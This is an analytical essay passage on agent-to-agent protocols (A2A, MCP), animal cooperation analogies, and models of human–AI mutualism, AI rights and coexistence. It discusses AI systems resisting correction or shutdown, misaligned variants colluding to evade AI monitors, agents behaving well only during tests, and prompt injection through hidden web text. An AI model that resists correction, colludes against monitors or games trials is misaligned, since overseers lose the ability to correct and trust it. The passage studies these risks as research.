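Suppose a bakery's purchasing agent asks a haulage company's agent to have 200 kilograms of butter moved in a refrigerated truck "by Friday". Different companies built the two agents, which have never dealt with each other. The steps in this example follow the two specifications.

| Step | What the standards settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
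| The bakery's agent fetches the haulier's card | Format of the card; who issued it, if it has a signature and the bakery's agent checks it | Whether the haulier's agent is any good at the skills it lists |
| It logs in and sends the request | Format of the message, version of the protocol, method of login | Whether "by Friday" means arrival or departure |
| The haulier's agent opens a task | A unique task number and a reported state | How much effort the agent makes |
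| It looks up trucks through MCP | Form of the query, and of the result if the tool has a schema for it | Whether the list of trucks is complete and correct |
| It asks for a missing detail | A state called "input required" and a way to reply | Whether the agent notices that it needs to ask |
| It returns a quote and marks the task completed | A result linked to the task | Whether a better quote was available, and who keeps any saving |

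Signatures on cards are optional. Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists them among the past year's security improvements. A valid signature can show who issued a card, but not whether the card's contents are true.

The gap in meaning has already caused trouble in practice. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both standards, describes how a cloud data company called Eon connected its assistant to outside agents. At Eon, "active customer" can mean different things in different teams and regions, so the right answer depends on who is asking. A2A has no standard place for the user's identity, so Eon put it into a field meant for grouping messages. This works because Eon controls both ends, but the bakery and the haulier could not rely on it.

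A2A reveals just as little about effort. The bakery's agent sees the states that the haulier's agent chooses to report, and "completed" is the haulier's own judgment. Eon found that A2A didn't carry enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it, so Eon's engineers wrote an extension. As for dividing the gains, neither the card nor the task has a field for a price. The parties can add one, but the standard doesn't help them agree on the price.

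The animal partnerships suggest five rules that might fill some of these gaps. Each is only a hypothesis about AI until somebody tests it on AI agents.

### An opening signal that selects willing partners

Honeyguides near the Hadza respond most readily to the local whistle, which helps them find people likely to open a bees' nest. A protocol could likewise start with a message that only a willing and suitable agent would send.

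Agent cards do part of this job. Eon's assistant uses the skills and sample questions on a card to decide which agent to ask. But a card describes an agent's general abilities, not whether it will accept a particular job. The haulier's agent can decline by marking the task rejected, though it might not do so until after it has started.

A card is also easy to fake. Anyone can imitate a honey hunter's whistle too, but a person who doesn't want honey has little reason to. A dishonest haulier has a reason to publish an attractive card, much as blennies benefit from looking like cleaner fish. An opening signal would select better partners if it were expensive for an unsuitable agent to send, for example if it required a deposit.

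The nearest AI evidence is Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, in which people cooperated more with GPT-5.2 when they could talk to it first. But everyone had to play with the partner they were given, so talking didn't help anyone choose a partner. The claim that an opening signal would select willing agents therefore rests only on argument.

### A prompt with a time window and a visible response

At Laguna, fishers catch most of their mullet by casting promptly and close to a dolphin's cue. Likewise, a request between agents should state how long it remains useful and what the sender will see if the partner has acted on it. If the haulier can hold a truck for ten minutes, even a perfect reply is useless after fifteen.

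A2A supports the second half of this rule better than the first. An agent can follow a task by asking repeatedly for updates, keeping a connection open or receiving notices. But the standard settings for a message include no deadline, and a request to cancel may fail. By default, the sender waits until the task ends or needs more input. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, calls this default sensible for a five-second answer and bad for a twenty-minute job.

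A dolphin also has an advantage over the bakery's agent, because the splash of a net doesn't depend on the fisher's honesty, while the sender of a task state can choose to send a false one. The bakery would do better to look for evidence that the haulier's agent doesn't control, such as a booking number that the truck's driver can confirm.

The closest thing to a test comes from Chirra and colleagues' game-playing programs, some of which checked whether a partner was keeping to a convention. The programs coordinated well with unfamiliar partners, which supports watching for a response, though the researchers didn't test that feature separately. The only evidence for the time window comes from the fishery, where the effect of timing is uncertain.

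### Payment that depends on joint success

A dolphin that drives mullet towards the fishers benefits when their nets break up the school, so it has a reason to do its part well. A fixed fee gives an agent no such reason. The haulier's agent, for example, would earn the same for the first truck it found as for the best one.

Agents that share a reward learn to coordinate, as the Hanabi players did in self-play. Contracts also raised scores in *CoopEval*, although the payments depended on each player's actions rather than on a joint result. So AI experiments have tested the general idea in training and in simple games, but not among agents that companies hire through A2A.

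Agents that share one payment may each skip an effort that would benefit the pair. Suppose two agents split 10 units equally if their joint result is correct. Each can make an extra effort that costs it 2 units and, if the other does its part, raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. That increase is worth 3 units to the pair, but an agent with a half share gains only 1.5, so it doesn't make the effort. Each agent would need at least two-thirds of the payment, which is impossible for both. Fishers and dolphins mostly avoid this problem because each keeps most of what it catches instead of splitting a fixed sum.

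Somebody must also judge whether the work succeeded. If the haulier's own "completed" message triggers the payment, the haulier gets paid for sending the message, whether or not it did the work. And agents can succeed together at other people's expense, as the sellers that kept prices high did.

### Small first stakes and free exit

Neither honeyguides nor hunters appear to lose much when a hunt fails, and either can leave, so it is safe to try working with a stranger. The animal cases support the second half of the rule more than the first, since the stakes don't grow as a hunter and a bird get to know each other. The argument for starting small comes from the study of repeated games.

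It addresses a weakness in reciprocity among software agents, which can cheat and return under a new name. Suppose all newcomers start with exchanges at a fraction *f* of full size and move to full size after one honest round. An established agent that cheats saves *c*, but under its new name it earns only *f*(*b* − *c*) in the next round instead of *b* − *c*. If the chance of another round is *w*, cheating doesn't pay when

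*w*(1 − *f*)(*b* − *c*) ≥ *c*, or *f* ≤ 1 − *c*/[*w*(*b* − *c*)].

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a 90% chance of another round, the first exchange can be at most 44% of full size and still deter cheats. If that chance is 50%, the limit is zero, so one trial round can't deter them. Honest newcomers also lose out because they have to start small too.

MCP software can follow a similar principle. A client can run a trusted server's read-only tools without asking and require a person's approval before anything destructive. The closest example in real use is GitHub's read-only mode, which Model Context Protocol reports is turned on by about 17% of users. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't test whether trust built on small jobs carries over to large ones.

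Free exit also has a disadvantage. In Crandall and colleagues' games, many people lost out by abandoning a good partnership. But nobody could switch partners, so the games don't show what would happen among agents that can. For now, both halves of this rule rest only on argument when applied to AI.

### Notice and re-testing when a partner changes

Honeyguides respond poorly to a foreign call, so a partner that has learned one set of signals may fail with another. The rule of giving notice of a change is based on this difficulty, since no bird or dolphin gives such notice.

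The AI evidence that changing a partner matters is stronger. The models in *CoopEval* differed in how readily they cooperated, and Hanabi agents scored badly with partners from other training runs. These experiments didn't test whether giving notice of the change and running a new trial would restore cooperation.

Current standards mainly give notice of changes in format. An MCP server that supports such notices should alert subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. Model Context Protocol now promises at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. A2A has been less stable. Ghumare writes that almost every guide from 2025, including his own, is now wrong in its details. Agentic AI Foundation lists changes to the names of the basic operations and task states.

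An agent card has a version number for the agent but no field for the model behind it. If the haulier replaced the model without changing the version number, the bakery would receive no warning. The bakery's agent could occasionally repeat a few old requests with known answers. If the new model misread one request in ten, 20 independent trials would have an 88% chance of revealing at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁰). The trials would be less useful against an agent that recognised them and behaved well only during them.

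### The case against the animal analogy

Honeyguides and hunters rely on calls because they have no common language. AI agents usually share a human language and can state what they want, by when and for how much. One sentence can replace a signal that took the animals generations to establish. Agents can still understand the same words differently, as they did when they mixed up rows and columns in a maze. A clearer opening message helped in that case, but engineers can think of that fix without studying honeyguides.

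People also build AI agents, whereas no hunter designed the honeyguide. A company can choose its agent's training and instructions, restrict its access, read its records and shut it down. It therefore has little reason to win the agent's cooperation the way a hunter must win that of a wild bird, which can leave. This objection is strong for a company's own agents but weaker when two companies' agents meet. Eon wanted its customers to be able to connect agents whose code Eon would never see. It has no more control over those agents than a hunter has over a honeyguide, and can only choose whether to deal with them.

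Partner choice is less effective when agents can be copied. A honeyguide that leads people to a snake misleads one group of hunters, but an operator can run thousands of copies of an agent with the same flaw. Switching from one copy to another doesn't avoid the flaw.

AI agents and their standards also change much faster than animal traditions form. Fishers at Laguna have worked with dolphins since the late 1800s. A2A went from version 0.3 to version 1.0 in under eight months, and Model Context Protocol plans a new version every six months. But language models can settle on a new convention quickly, so they may not need decades of stability. Rapid change does the most harm when one side changes and the other doesn't notice.

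The most serious difference may be manipulation. A honeyguide has only a few calls and can't tailor them to a particular hunter's hopes. An AI agent may model people well enough to work out what they want to hear and write it. Small first stakes would give little protection against such a partner, because it could behave well until the stakes were high. Language models can also be manipulated. Model Context Protocol warns that they can't reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or calendar entry. Since Eon's assistant chooses agents partly by the wording of their cards, the first text it reads from a stranger could mislead it.

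The animal evidence is also thin. It comes from a handful of partnerships, and researchers mostly study those that lasted. If many others had quick feedback and free exit but failed within a few years, nobody would know. Experiments have tested how honeyguides respond to calls, but explanations of why wild partners don't cheat people rest mostly on observation and interviews. Such evidence can suggest a rule but can't show how often it works.

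Engineers could have reached all five rules without the animal cases, since economists study deposits and contracts, and web developers already use time limits and version numbers. The animal cases add a working example of cooperation in which neither side needs to understand what the other intends. That is a reason to test simple rules on AI agents, but it doesn't show that those rules will be enough.

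### Horses as a rival model

In *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024) propose that AI should complement people as horses, which people control, have done, with each side supplying what the other lacks. Horses see clearly along the horizon but poorly above and below it, while people have better depth perception and can plan. A rider learns to predict the horse, the horse learns to read the rider's hands and legs, and each adjusts to the other's response.

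The partnership between horse and rider depends on training and control. In Jarrahi and Ahalt's analogy, "taming" an AI means reducing the harm it might do, "habituation" means fitting it to a real workplace, and reins correspond to human oversight. A horse may act on its own judgment within limits, for instance when it senses danger, but the rider stays responsible. This partnership does not meet the definition of human–wildlife cooperation used for honeyguides and dolphins, because people breed and train the horse.

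The paper contains no experiment. The research it cites supports separate claims about horses and AI, for example that horses and people see differently, that ChatGPT has performed inconsistently, and that AI can help radiologists by marking suspicious areas on scans. None of this shows that a method that works on horses also works on AI. The paper compares taming to *adversarial training*, which exposes a model to deceptive inputs so that it handles them better. Both involve practice with difficult situations, but success with one isn't evidence that the other works. The argument from reins to rules for AI also rests on a metaphor. Oversight of AI may well be wise, but the case for it has to be based on how AI systems behave.

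*Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) had proposed a more equal arrangement, in which people and AI learn about each other and improve together. It also offered a framework and plans for studies, but no results. Okumura and colleagues later used a naming game to test something similar on a small scale, with mixed results.

The horse and honeyguide partnerships are models for different relationships, and the bakery has both kinds. It can train, restrict and correct its own agent, roughly as a rider does a horse, but with the haulier's agent it has to rely on choosing well, checking the result and being able to leave. An experiment could compare the two approaches by giving two groups of people the same AI partner, under close supervision in one group and with pay for joint results and freedom to leave in the other. Better work and fewer serious mistakes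 under supervision would support Jarrahi and Ahalt's model.

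## What happens when one partner no longer needs the other

Being able to leave protects a partner only if the other side needs what that partner supplies. Cheap sugar made honeyguides less useful to people, and petroleum made orcas less useful to the whalers they had helped. AI could likewise stop needing people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a mathematical model of bargaining to examine this possibility.

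Mohseni argues against the hope that people and AI will stay good partners whatever goals the AI has. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks there may still be well-paid jobs for most people even if AI is better at every task. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subservient because people set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson would rely on laws that all sides accept.

### What a bargain guarantees

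For people, Mohseni sets the *no-interaction baseline* at how well off they were before AI. The *disagreement point* is how well off they would be if bargaining with the AI failed. It can be worse than the baseline because the AI would still be there.

Suppose a community had an income of 10 before AI. AI systems then outbid it for land and energy, so without a deal it would have only 6. If the AI offers a deal worth 7, the community accepts. Nobody has used force, and both sides gain by agreeing, but the community has 3 less than it had before AI, so the relationship isn't a mutualism. By contrast, a honeyguide that hunters ignore is about as well off as it would be if there were no hunters, because it can still eat insects.

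In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. Five quantities affect whether people end up above their baseline.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability (*κ*) | How much the AI achieves of its own goal with each unit of resources |
| Independence (*θ*) | The fraction of that output the AI could still produce without people's help, from 0 to 1 |
| Share people need (*x*ₕ) | The share of resources that makes people as well off as before AI |
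| Upkeep share | The share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
| Alignment (*α*) | The weight the AI's own goals give to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |

In this model, an AI's "goals" are a summary of what it reliably does, whether or not it has feelings or wishes.

### How long exchange can work

An AI with no alignment leaves people resources only to keep their help. If people get a share *x*, the AI produces *κ*(1 − *x*) with their help. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces *κθ*. It therefore gains from exchange only if

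*κ*(1 − *x*) > *κθ*, or *x* < 1 − *θ*.

People do better than before AI only if their share, *x*, is greater than *x*ₕ. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only while *θ* is below 1 − *x*ₕ. People's share must also cover upkeep, or people's help stops, so *θ* must also be below 1 minus the upkeep share.

Capability cancels out. A more capable AI gains more from people's help, but it also produces more without them, in the same proportion.

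Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people reach 0.632 with a quarter of them, so *x*ₕ is 0.25. The table assumes that upkeep takes less than that quarter.

| Independence (*θ*) | Upper limit on what the AI would leave people | Human welfare at that limit | Can exchange keep people above 0.632? |
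|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.96 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 40% | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.63 | No |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.33 | No |

Exchange fails once independence reaches 0.75, long before the AI can do without people entirely.

#### Being needed is not enough

Even when the AI needs people, it may not have to give them much. Suppose it depends on them completely, upkeep takes 5% of resources, and people would lose half their pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it can offer them as little as about 9.5% of the resources. People would be no worse off than if they refused, but their welfare would be half what it was before AI.

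In one scenario Mohseni computed, the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. Exchange stops keeping people above their baseline once independence reaches about 0.34, although a share that would benefit both sides exists until independence reaches 0.67. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of settings. Such a share existed in 62% of them, but the bargain kept both sides above their baselines without alignment in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

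People have a second kind of leverage if they can damage the AI's output when bargaining fails. With a fully independent AI and an *x*ₕ of 0.25, the damage would have to exceed a quarter of what the AI could produce. A fixed amount of damage also matters less as the AI becomes more capable. For example, a loss of 5 is half of an output of 10 but a twentieth of an output of 100. Such a threat might preserve people's standard of living, but the relationship would not be a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

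Leverage may also belong to only a few people. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than its disagreement point. In another computed example, 5% of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until independence passes 0.92, while everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose. If they had the same bargaining power as the controlling group and no more to lose, they would also need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

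### How much alignment would have to replace need

When *θ* is 1, people's help adds nothing, and an AI with no alignment loses by leaving them anything. Leaving them the share they need reduces its output by *κx*ₕ and gives them a welfare of 0.632. The AI weights output by 1 − *α* and human welfare by *α*, so it gains from leaving them that share only if 0.632*α* is greater than (1 − *α*)*κx*ₕ. Alignment must therefore be at least

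*κx*ₕ/(*κx*ₕ + 0.632).

With *x*ₕ at 0.25, the requirement is about 0.80 when capability is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100. These are minimum values for any way of splitting the gains. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirement rises to about 0.87 and 0.99, respectively.

The numbers depend on the units in which the model measures output and welfare, so nobody could test whether a real AI reaches 0.98. The trend towards 1 holds in any fixed units, but only if an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI, relative to its value to people, as the AI's capability grows. Mohseni calls this the premise of *insatiable goals*. The premise makes a large difference, since 42% of the settings needed an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, and none did when it did not.

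### Will AI stop needing people?

The model assumes that independence grows with capability. But an AI could surpass people at mathematics and still rely on them to make its chips and run its power stations. Mohseni names two developments that would end this dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. The dependence need not end if new tasks for people keep appearing.

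#### Cells that lost a partner

Mitochondria, the small structures that help supply energy in most complex cells, descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Their partnership with the host is among the longest-lasting between very unequal partners. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) explains that between 1,000 and 3,000 of the bacterium's genes disappeared or moved to the host's nucleus. The host now makes most of the proteins that mitochondria use, so mitochondria have survived, but under the host's control.

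*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, has no mitochondria. Many of its relatives live with little oxygen and have reduced mitochondria that supply less energy or none. Most such organisms still need them to assemble the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins require. Karnkowska and Hampl report that *Monocercomonoides* assembles these clusters using genes that came from bacteria.

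Replacing that job was probably not enough by itself for the cell to lose its mitochondrion. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) reports no sign of mitochondria in two related species either, and dates the loss to about 100 million years ago. But a more distant relative that lives outside animals has the same replacement genes and still keeps a reduced mitochondrion, whose only essential role seems to be supplying material for another chemical process. Novák and colleagues suggest that moving into animals' guts may have made that process unnecessary, after which the cell could lose the mitochondrion.

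A host can therefore still need its partner for a minor job after finding another way to do the partner's main one. This gives some support to the hope that people will stay useful to AI, and so does the rarity of organisms that have lost their mitochondria. Karnkowska and Hampl knew of only one in 2016. But the cells had to acquire replacement genes by chance, whereas AI developers deliberately try to automate human work. A minor job also does not guarantee good terms, since an AI that needs people only a little will offer them little in return.

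#### Horses after the tractor

Replacement was much faster on American farms. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) puts the number of horses and mules at 26.5 million in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) explains that tractors did more work in less time. A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating expenses per acre by up to half for some tasks. From 1948 to 1958, inspected slaughterhouses killed horses and mules for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. The number killed equaled about 40% of the decline in horses and mules on farms.

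Horses also took up resources that farmers could use for other things. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that about 93 million acres of cropland went to feeding horses and mules in 1915. In the model, an independent AI has the same kind of reason to stop leaving resources to people.

Horse numbers had recovered to about 9.2 million by 2003, according to the survey Kilby considers most complete. People now keep horses mainly for recreation and company. In the model's terms, care has replaced exchange, but it supports far fewer horses than exchange did at its peak.

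The comparison with people is loose because horses could not own land or make contracts, and their owners controlled their breeding. The fall in numbers also starts from the height of the partnership, whereas the model's baseline is how well a partner would do if the other did not exist. The case shows how quickly a useful partner can lose its role, but not that horses ended up below that baseline.

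### Why less aligned AIs may spread

So far the AI has been a single party, but developers copy, modify and retire AI systems all the time. Mohseni also considers a population of variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share *x*ₐ, and misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, so its expected loss is *σq*. Misaligned variants spread when

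*σq* < *x*ₐ.

Suppose aligned variants keep 75% of their resources and leave 25% to people. If monitors catch half the misaligned variants and take 40% of the resources of each one caught, misaligned variants keep 80% on average, so they do better than the aligned variants and spread. If monitors catch 90% and take half, misaligned variants keep only 55% on average and die out.

Sanctions in this model serve the same purpose as a soybean plant's treatment of unproductive bacteria. They can come from official monitors, a developer who retires an AI model, or a customer who stops using it.

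Monitoring becomes fragile if the monitors are AIs from the same population and the misaligned ones don't report each other. If *z* is the misaligned share of the population, detection falls from its starting level *q*₀ to *q*₀(1 − *z*). The tipping point is then

1 − *x*ₐ/(*σq*₀).

With the stricter monitoring in the example, this is 1 − 0.25/0.45, or about 44%. Misaligned variants die out below that share, but above it they take over because too few aligned monitors remain. Monitors from outside the population would avoid this problem, though detection could still get harder if AIs had a reason to hide what they can do.

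One well-aligned AI among many would not be enough. If several AIs give some weight to human welfare, each benefits when another helps humans, so the less aligned ones can leave that to the most aligned. The AIs that do the helping then grow more slowly and control less and less.

The selection result depends on the assumption that variants spread faster when they keep more resources. Developers and customers might instead favour AIs that benefit people, which would be a strong sanction against the others. The closest experimental evidence is the selection simulation in *CoopEval*, where cooperation spread or disappeared depending on what the rules rewarded.

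### Reasons people might still do well

Smith's case for human jobs rests on *comparative advantage*. Suppose an hour of AI time can produce research worth 100 or bookkeeping worth 10, while an hour of a person's time produces bookkeeping worth 5. The AI is better at both, but each hour it spends on bookkeeping means giving up research worth 100. Two hours of human work free an hour of AI time, so hiring people makes sense as long as AI time is scarce.

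Mohseni replies that this shows people add something, but not that they add enough. If their help accounts for 10% of an unaligned AI's output, the AI will leave them at most 10% of the resources, even if they need 25%. Competition among AIs for human workers could push people's share up to that limit but not beyond it. Smith also recognises an exception. If people can turn energy into computing power, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable.

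Another objection is that, with economic growth, supporting people could take very few resources. If resources become more productive in human hands as fast as AI becomes more capable, the required alignment stops rising. For example, if *s* always equals *κ*, the required level stays at about 0.73 even when the AI has all the bargaining power. Mohseni accepts this but points out that an independent AI with no alignment would still lose something by supporting people, however little they needed.

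The required alignment also stays below 1 if the AI's goals are satiable, meaning that beyond some point more resources add little. An agent whose only goal is to book a truck by Friday has little use for more land once the truck is booked. Mohseni supports the premise of insatiable goals by citing arguments that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but those arguments don't show that developers will build AIs with such goals.

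Some alignment may be necessary even then. Besides having enough to live on, people may value being able to correct an AI, and an AI with any goal of its own has a reason to resist correction. In an extension of the model, the AI accepts human control only if it gives enough weight to human welfare, and the weight required rises as people use that control more reliably to correct it.

An AI that doesn't need people may also have little reason to harm them. Mohseni attributes this argument to Barnett (2024) and agrees with part of it. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking what people have, mutualism ends, but people keep what they would have had without the partnership. They would end up worse off only if the AI competed with them for land, energy or materials, which it would do if its goals were insatiable.

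### Legal rights as a basis for trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people could make conflict with advanced AIs less likely by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal concerns AIs that are at least as capable as people and have goals that partly conflict with ours.

Under present law, companies own AI systems and can switch them off or retrain them. An AI that would lose its goals this way has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to stop it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by trying to disable the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did.

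In "AI Rights for Human Safety", Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would solve the problem. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense. A contract not to destroy each other would fail too, because the injured side might not survive a breach to sue. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as people giving an AI computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Each exchange would benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more would make peace worth more than attack. Fines could also deter an AI that owned property.

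The experiments in *CoopEval* give the argument limited support because the contracts were enforced automatically. A court might not be able to enforce a judgment against an AI more capable than the people trying to collect.

Mohseni objects that trade prevents conflict only while it is worth more to the AI than defecting. The earlier condition for reciprocity was *w* ≥ *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance of another exchange, *c* is what the AI gives up, and *b* is what people's help is worth to it. Once *b* falls below *c*, *c*/*b* is greater than 1, so no probability of another exchange is high enough to meet the condition.

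Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to offer for longer than many think, partly because of comparative advantage. They also say that rights would not solve every problem, and their argument does not cover AIs so powerful that they would neither need people nor risk anything by attacking them. The two papers therefore disagree mostly about how long trade can last. Both are compatible with legal rights making conflict less likely for a time and then ceasing to do so.

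Laws would protect people if they still bound AIs that no longer needed humans, but someone would have to enforce those laws. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI's alignment. If the law works through a constraint built into each AI, that constraint is a form of alignment.

Timing also makes commitments difficult. In a two-stage version of Mohseni's model, people can halt AI development while they still have leverage. They may halt it even when continuing could benefit both sides, because the AI can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. A binding commitment to a future share would remove this reason to halt, but people would have to secure it before they lost their leverage.

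### Coexistence through governance

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful about lasting mutualism. In this account, people and AI shape each other's development, and each depends on the other, with AI systems needing things such as data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. Institutions keep the relationship beneficial by monitoring AI, releasing it in stages and making harmful decisions reversible.

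Chakraborty simulated how human welfare, AI development, governance and conflict affect one another over time. A *coexistence index* is high when the first three are high and conflict is low. A *domination index* measures how far AI has pulled ahead of people and governance.

| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Average conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
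| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Excessive governance scores badly partly because the index counts AI development as a benefit. Someone who cared only about avoiding domination would rate excessive governance as highly as moderate governance.

The outcome also depended on starting conditions. Chakraborty ran the model from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI and 7% in a state with little benefit for anyone. Domination mostly occurred when AI started out highly developed. As with Mohseni's settings, these percentages apply to the chosen range of starting points, not to the real world.

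Chakraborty also proved that a more general version of the model settles into the same stable state wherever it starts, if governance and other restraining forces outweigh the strongest mutual reinforcement between people and AI. That proof can't apply to the simulated system, which reached different outcomes from different starting points.

In both models, highly capable AI can end a mutualism, and restraints on AI matter. The models differ on whether exchange can last, largely because they treat dependence differently. Chakraborty keeps the strength of the benefit that people and AI give each other fixed during each run, whereas Mohseni assumes that AI's need for people shrinks. Chakraborty lists changing dependence as future work. A simulation in which AI's benefit from people falls towards zero would show whether governance alone could keep people well off.
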